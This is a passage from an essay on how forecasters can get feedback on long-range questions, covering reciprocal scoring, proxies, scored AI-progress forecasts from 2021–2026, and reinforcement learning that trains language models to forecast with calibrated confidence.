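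The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the outcomes, so participants in the reciprocal group had good reason to expect the panel to try to forecast accurately. The experiment does not show what happens when two groups are scored only against each other. Participants also made all their forecasts before receiving any score, so the experiment tested an incentive rather than learning from feedback.

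Karger and colleagues' second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under current policies and under 13 alternatives. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast under current policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in 2021 through September. The teams shared a large error despite their agreement. Their policy rankings may still have been good, and some later research supports parts of them, but nobody can observe what the alternative policies would have done if adopted that August.

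### Learning to agree

Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster cares both about being right and about winning the prize. Let t be her estimate of the truth and m the average forecast she expects from the others. If she gives these aims weights of α and π, her best report is

(αt + πm) / (α + π)

In the model, a forecaster's own estimate (t) equals the forecast she expects from others (m), because everyone's information is unbiased and she has no reason to think others will see things differently. But suppose she thinks an AI catastrophe has a 30% chance and expects the others to say 10%. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 15%. If she is scored every month, she will get better at predicting the others' forecasts, whether or not those are right.

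Karger and colleagues' remedy is to choose forecasters whose records give little reason to expect bias. For AI risk, those records come from other kinds of questions. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

The method also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. Karger and colleagues reply that somebody else in a large tournament will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This reasoning holds for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased AI model that only its developer's employees have seen, so an employee predicting outsiders' forecasts would do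 best to ignore that model.

The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they also paid for persuasive arguments and for correct forecasts of intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If people who predict others' views well also know more about the world, this result is some evidence that the risks are low. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own views were close to typical would have found others' views easier to predict.

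Other peer-prediction methods have people give their own answer and predict other people's answers. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents expect AGI by 2035 and the geometric average of their predictions for that share was 20%, everyone who gave that answer receives ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. Respondents also receive points for predicting the shares accurately. The reasoning is that people take their own opinion as a sign that it is common, and so expect it to be more common than others predict.

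A minority can therefore earn a good score without imitating the majority. In choice-matching, a related method that Karger and colleagues describe, a person's score also depends on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's responses. Both methods reward honesty only under assumptions about what people believe about one another, and even when those hold, honest people can all be wrong about AGI.

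### Early signs of a late event

A short-run proxy is a question that resolves soon and is thought to carry information about one that resolves late. Unlike a panel's opinion, it is an event in the world, so forecasters can get ordinary outcome feedback. To use the answer, a forecaster needs to judge how likely it would be both if the late event were coming and if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives

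new odds = old odds × P(answer if the event comes) / P(answer if it does not)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 2 to 3. She thinks AI systems have an 80% chance of completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2040, and a 40% chance if it won't. If AI systems complete such projects by then, she doubles her odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. If they don't, she multiplies her original odds by 20/60, which gives 2 to 9, or 18%.

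The next table compares this question with two others. The last column is the improvement she should expect in her Brier score for AGI by 2040, assuming her probabilities are right.

| Type of question | Chance of "yes" if AGI comes / does not | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and relevant | 80% / 40% | 57% | 18% | 0.037 |
| Expected either way | 95% / 90% | 41% | 25% | 0.002 |
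| Unlikely but telling | 10% / 1% | 87% | 38% | 0.011 |

A "yes" to the third question would change her mind the most, but she gives it less than a 5% chance. The first question is more useful because both answers are plausible and either would change her mind. A good proxy therefore has an uncertain outcome whose probability depends on whether the late event is coming. A test that nearly everyone expects AI to pass is a poor proxy, even if it concerns an important ability.

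The weak point is the two conditional probabilities, which are themselves judgments about the distant future. When the software question resolves, her score depends only on the 56% chance she gave to "yes" (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40%). Someone who thinks software projects have nothing to do with AGI could also have said 56% and would get the same score. Practice on such questions can therefore improve her forecasts about software without teaching her whether the outcomes are evidence about AGI.

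Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest testing how well forecasters can predict one another's judgments of which questions are informative. That would bring back the danger that forecasters learn to agree with one another. Karger et al. argue that better methods would still be worth having if they improved forecasts only modestly and only one to five years ahead.

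Using several proxies at once also risks counting the same evidence twice. If a "yes" on either of two questions would double the odds on its own, treating the questions as independent would raise her forecast from 40% to 73% after two "yes" answers. If both answers depend on the same advance in software, the second adds almost nothing, and she should stay near the 57% she reached after the first.

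### Questions with a condition

Forecasters can also answer questions that apply only if something else happens, such as how many people AI incidents will harm if a government passes a licensing law. Organisers usually pair such a question with one about the same outcome if the law does not pass. They can score only the question whose condition comes true, and cancel the other.

The difference between the two answers is not a reliable measure of the law's effect, because it can also reflect the circumstances in which the law would pass. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate this with a mask mandate. Deaths may make a mandate more likely, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one even if she is sure that masks save lives.

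For example, suppose severe and mild epidemics are equally likely. A government will impose a mandate in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones. Without a mandate, a severe epidemic kills 400,000 people and a mild one 200,000, and a mandate prevents a tenth of those deaths. The honest answers are then

with a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000

without a mandate: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000

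The mandate appears to cause 84,000 deaths, although it saves lives in both kinds of epidemic. A government might likewise pass a strict AI law because its advisers have become alarmed, and accurate forecasts would then predict more harm with the law than without it.

Karger and colleagues address this by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the question an official wants answered, but it usually has no observable outcome, so they score it reciprocally, as they did in the COVID-19 study. An ordinary conditional question can give forecasters feedback from a real outcome, but its answer may mislead the official.

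### Choosing people by their short-run record

If no substitute is good enough, an official could instead find people who forecast well over months and trust their forecasts for decades ahead. This works only if people who are accurate over months also tend to be accurate over decades, and old forecasts are little help in checking that. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser found that few old forecasts stated their confidence and many were too vague to judge. One that he cites, a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, is precise enough to check but has no probability attached.

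Some of the best evidence comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could fully score only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the probabilities that specialists and other well-educated forecasters gave to events within 5, 10 and 25 years. These events included particular countries declaring themselves nuclear powers and particular borders changing.

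Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a Brier score of 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the others. They also beat a forecast based on the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. Calibration was almost the same in both groups, and the specialists' advantage was mostly in discrimination. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast.

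Specialists therefore did better on the same subject both in the short run and over 25 years. That is encouraging, but it compares only two subjects, and the short and long forecasts shared some outcomes. For instance, Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and the 1988 sample had just four specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results may not carry over to a technology that changes as fast as AI.

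The study included a check that doesn't require knowing the outcome. If an event has a constant 10% chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this rule implies. Proliferation specialists came closest to it, although across both subjects expertise made no significant difference. A forecaster can get this feedback the same day, but it shows only whether her forecasts are consistent with each other. A risk that changes over time need not follow the rule.

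In 1997, participants also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average probabilities.

| Group | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two periods. Trusting them more about the next two periods as a result would gain almost nothing, because both groups gave nearly the same answers for those periods. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that an attack before 2007 would have reversed the specialists' lead, giving them an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21, compared with 2.63 for the others.

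The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides more direct evidence on AI. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on these questions and the probabilities they had given to various long-term risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, though experts had been less wrong about AI progress. An official who gave more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore have had no clear reason to change her estimate of AI risk.

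These correlations do not show that short-run skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody yet knows which participants were right about the risks. A score based on 38 questions, some of them closely related, is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Differences between the participants are harder to detect because they were all fairly capable, scoring far better than members of the public.

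More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. The institute can then test whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. It plans to repeat the comparison with questions that resolve in 2050.

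## What happened when forecasts about AI were scored

The resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are part of a longer record of AI forecasts. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of benchmark scores (AI systems' results on standard sets of test problems), company revenues and other figures that anyone can look up a year or so later. People who answer these questions can then see how accurate their forecasts about AI were. Some of them have since answered similar questions again, so we can check whether their errors shrank.

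### Two rounds of one contest

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

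Part of the miss came from bad luck, because the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed, and part came from Hypermind's cap on how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for an uncapped forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Its members gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that score four years earlier. However, AI improved more slowly than forecasters expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

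Steinhardt hoped that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises, but a year later *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported mixed results. The second set of Hypermind forecasts closed in August 2022, after the first results were out. This time the MATH result fell within the forecasters' range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median for MMLU looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already have beaten it. One reader asked whether the second set included old forecasts that nobody had updated, which would make it a poor test of learning.

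Steinhardt himself did better. After being surprised in 2022, he registered his own forecasts for 2023. The results landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and Metaculus users did about as well. He also compared his MATH forecast for 2024 with that of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The medians were nearly the same, but he had given a very high score more probability, which he attributed mainly to having practised calibration more. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one person and two resolved questions.

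### The tournament's AI questions

The tournament's 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, and some of them knew about the first Steinhardt results. One wrote that he took the miss on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although a system called Minerva reached 50% in the summer of 2022. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, but not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to what eventually happened.

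| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as one forecaster, the average logarithmic score on the four outcomes is −2.6 for the superforecasters and −1.6 for the experts. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they may count as little more than one observation. In that case the ratio is only between 2 and 4, as it is for each individual question.

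The participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology and overestimated progress. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million. The superforecasters doubted new technology more than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

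Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods across the 38 resolved questions, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the method that extended the trend.

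The institute published these results in September 2025, three years after the forecasts. By then the benchmarks were out of date, and forecasters who wanted to learn from the results would have had to remember why they gave a particular probability in 2022.

### A survey with better results

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that could be scored sooner. Around the end of 2024, it asked for forecasts about the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had found the survey through the site's posts on X or its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were far from typical. The research group Epoch AI published the median forecasts beside the actual results.

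| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
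| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | No result |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
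| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the error on OSWorld doubled when the post's figure for the result was later corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. The FrontierMath forecast was also easier than it looks. About a week after the first people answered, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered after that, so they had to predict a rise to 41% from 24% rather than from 2%.

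The forecasters gave reasons for some of their errors. Many expected companies to avoid publicizing high Cybench scores, because a model that does well at hacking tasks invites scrutiny. They also doubted that AI could give meaningful help with biological and similar weapons to people with only basic training. The revenue question used a starting figure that was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

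The persuasion question never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework in April 2025, so forecasters got no feedback on it. On the other three risk questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting ability. OpenAI also assigns the risk levels itself, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as the models' abilities.

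Accurate benchmark forecasts don't necessarily support the same people's timelines. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that the benchmark results would "naively" put human-level machine intelligence on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected it after 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it sooner (slightly better, but not significantly so). The scores also give no feedback on how much benchmarks matter, and Epoch AI points out that two people who disagree about that can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on AGI.

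### The same people, asked again

Surveys repeated with different respondents are hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. They leave open whether researchers learned from events or followed an old habit of predicting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit could explain 2047, which was 24 years away, but not 2061, which was more than 40 years away. A change in who answered could also have moved the median.

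The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids that last problem by surveying the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members gave probabilities for how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

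Individual answers moved more than these averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. So many large reductions are odd if everyone was responding to the same year of fast AI progress, and some of the change is probably inconsistency in how people answer a vague question. Nobody can score either set of answers before 2040.

The panel's shorter-term questions have produced clearer feedback. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had published its report on the earlier underestimates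 two or three months before the survey. Panelists who had read it did not adjust enough, though many may never have seen it. The size of the miss is also imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

In the spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast the evaluation organisation METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end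 of the year and was close to the other two.

These forecasters had been wrong in the same direction before and were starting from an up-to-date figure. They expected rapid progress, with estimates for the end of the year more than double that figure. Yet about four-fifths of the rise that the median expert and superforecaster expected by December came within three weeks.

### Famous problems in mathematics

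The largest errors concerned mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

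Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, had given a 7% chance to a solution by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas might be wider. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reports that in the summer of 2026, months before the solution came, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance to one that year.

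*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, much better than a 5% forecast would. But if the yearly chance is constant, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, so the median expert may have been almost as surprised as the people who said 5%. The score doesn't show this because the deadline is so distant.

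The 5% forecast may still have been a good one, since events given 5% should happen one time in twenty. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, listed five things on Planned Obsolescence that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of the year. She expected to be right about roughly four. She was wrong about AI writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch, but she had expected about one miss. The low forecasts for famous problems are more worrying because they came after several other underestimates.

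### Learning from a miss

Todd's review also covers other groups of forecasters and the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd chose which predictions to include, so his ranking is an informed impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

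His own record shows more about how a forecaster might learn. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before his forecast, and with less information, the AI Digest respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but by his count AI had reached 53% a year before then. Results for three of his other forecasts have stayed within his intervals, including his forecast of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon.

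Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally hard. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a system that went from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%. He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

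Todd describes something closer to environmental feedback than to performance feedback. He learned from the outcomes what predicts benchmark scores, but they did not give him a measured rate of overconfidence to correct for. Like Stone and Opel's art lecture, this kind of feedback can improve discrimination and still leave people overconfident. Todd thinks one of his remaining forecasts, $225 billion of annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

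Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of feedback on AI forecasts. The people in these contests who forecast again after a miss had also had another year to read the news, and no similar group forecast again without seeing its results. A panel that surveys the same people every month could run such a test cheaply by showing a random half of them their scores before the next survey.

### Updating upward is not calibration

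A forecaster who has underestimated several results can correct her average error by raising every forecast, but she may also be wrong about how uncertain she should be. Suppose her 90% intervals for benchmark scores extend 10 points either side of her best guesses, and the results average 10 points above those guesses, with a standard deviation of 15. If the results follow a normal distribution, her possible corrections would have the following effects.

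| Correction | Share of results inside her 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Raise the intervals by 10 points | 50% |
| Widen them to 25 points either side | 83% |
| Raise and widen them | 90% |

Raising her guesses hardly helps because her intervals were much too narrow. If the next results matched her original guesses, the raised intervals would be 10 points too high and would again contain only 41% of them. The wider intervals would still do reasonably well.

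Narrow intervals appear to be common in forecasts about AI. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Before he could grade any answers, he concluded that the readers were probably overconfident. He could do this because intervals that don't overlap can't all contain the true value. If half of a group is 90% sure that a figure will be below 50 and the other half is 90% sure that it will be above 60, at least half of the group will be wrong whatever the figure turns out to be.

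Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to judge how much to correct a forecast. In her review of 2025, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion. She then forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate for the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. The best result at the time was just under five hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

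She had good reason to raise it, since AI agents had also completed some very long programming projects. But the estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could make tasks long enough to keep measuring AI's true time horizon through the end of the year. Forecasters can therefore lose feedback when AI improves faster than the tests that measure it.

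Raising every forecast would also have made some of them worse. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-Bench scores and public concern. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research task its AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. A forecaster who had learned from benchmarks to expect faster progress everywhere would have overestimated progress on these research tasks.

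### One large miss or a failing method

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the repeated underestimates. The first is that good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because all AI abilities improve together, their misses between 2022 and 2026 amount to one large miss. If so, their future AI forecasts should be about as good as their forecasts on other subjects.

The second explanation is that superforecasters' usual method fails for AI. They typically start from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in similar cases, and adjust it slightly for the present case. In most fields this works better than reasoning from a big idea. AI may be an exception, because one big idea, scaling laws, has worked unusually well there. Scaling laws describe how models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data.

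The timing of the misses counts against the first explanation. One surprise could make a 2022 forecast wrong on many questions, but forecasts made in December 2025 started from the higher level that AI had reached by then. They would be too low again only if progress accelerated further or forecasters had not learned enough from the previous acceleration. Progress may well have accelerated further. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely and doesn't rely on distant base rates, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

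Older results also fit the first explanation better than they fit a permanent failure. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". By contrast, Piper and a co-author found that language models surprised researchers, superforecasters and most others in 2022 and 2023, so the problem may have started around then.

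The second explanation needs refining, because "base rate" can refer to different facts about the past. The rate at which mathematicians used to solve famous problems was a terrible guide to 2026, but the recent rate of improvement on a benchmark has often been a decent guide. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended such a trend to estimate when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting questions. The best model was 0.020 Brier points behind and models were gaining about 0.016 a year, which put parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up, a few months earlier than estimated but well within the interval.

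Reasoning from big ideas has also produced errors. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, at first by a wide margin, as its co-authors acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). People who always expect rapid progress will also score well when progress is rapid, whether or not their reasoning is sound, and this may explain some of the AI Digest respondents' success.

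Forecasters who relied on how slowly technology and mathematics usually advance did worst, and they kept making the same kind of error after the first results were out. On balance, this suggests a specific weakness more than a single instance of bad luck. Those who followed recent trends in AI did better, although they too were often slow to believe that a trend had steepened. This is a reason to give superforecasters' later dates for AGI less weight than their general record would suggest. It is much weaker evidence about their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was also unrelated to beliefs about risk.

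The tournament's next results, in 2030, will do little to show which of the two explanations is right. Participants made these forecasts in 2022, so if they prove too low, the cause may be the same surprise that made the earlier forecasts too low. Forecasts made now, starting from AI's current level, are a better test. Over the next few years, some should prove too high and others too low if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, forecasters who rely on the older base rates should keep forecasting too low.

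## Language models trained on resolved questions

A person who forecasts AI progress may see a few dozen results in a year, but a language model can receive far more feedback. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 17,000 scored forecasts, eight for each of 2,113 questions, while the people in Moore and colleagues' analysis had 344 questions in three years. If people misjudge AI mainly because they get too little feedback, models trained this way should do better.

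### How the training works

To train a language model to forecast by reinforcement learning, researchers start with a question that has already resolved, such as whether a parliament passed its budget by 31 March. They pick a cutoff date, say 1 March, and give the model only information published before it. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. A program then computes a reward from the probability and the outcome, for example the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make reasoning that earned a high reward more likely.

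Usually the model answers each question several times, and the program compares the attempts. Suppose four attempts give the budget a 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% chance of passing, and it passes. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.155. The update makes the reasoning behind the two attempts with below-average errors more likely, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. On a single question, the update therefore favours the forecast that was most extreme in the right direction. The updates balance only over many questions, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

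*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common training method can favor overconfident forecasts even under a proper score. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 100% scores 0.01 better than a forecast of 90% when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average, as it should under a proper score. But the training method divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. The 100% forecast then earns more reward on average, because it gains nine times out of ten and loses the same amount only once.

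With this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. A proper score therefore isn't enough to produce honest forecasts if the learning procedure distorts the score.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards cause overconfidence

Developers often train models on mathematics and factual questions with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so a lucky guess made with 99% confidence earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to correct this. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. Their reward is

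c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which yields p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would receive 0, so the reward would favour the wrong answer.

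Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With right-or-wrong rewards, the model got 63.0% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.37. It would have had the same error if it had claimed certainty every time, since 37% of its answers were wrong. With the Brier term, it got 62.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.03.

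On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 after training with the Brier term, 0.46 after training with right-or-wrong rewards and 0.40 before any training. Training with the Brier term therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but the error was seven times as large as on the kind of question used in training. Like the people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained, the model was less well calibrated on other questions than its record on practice questions suggested.

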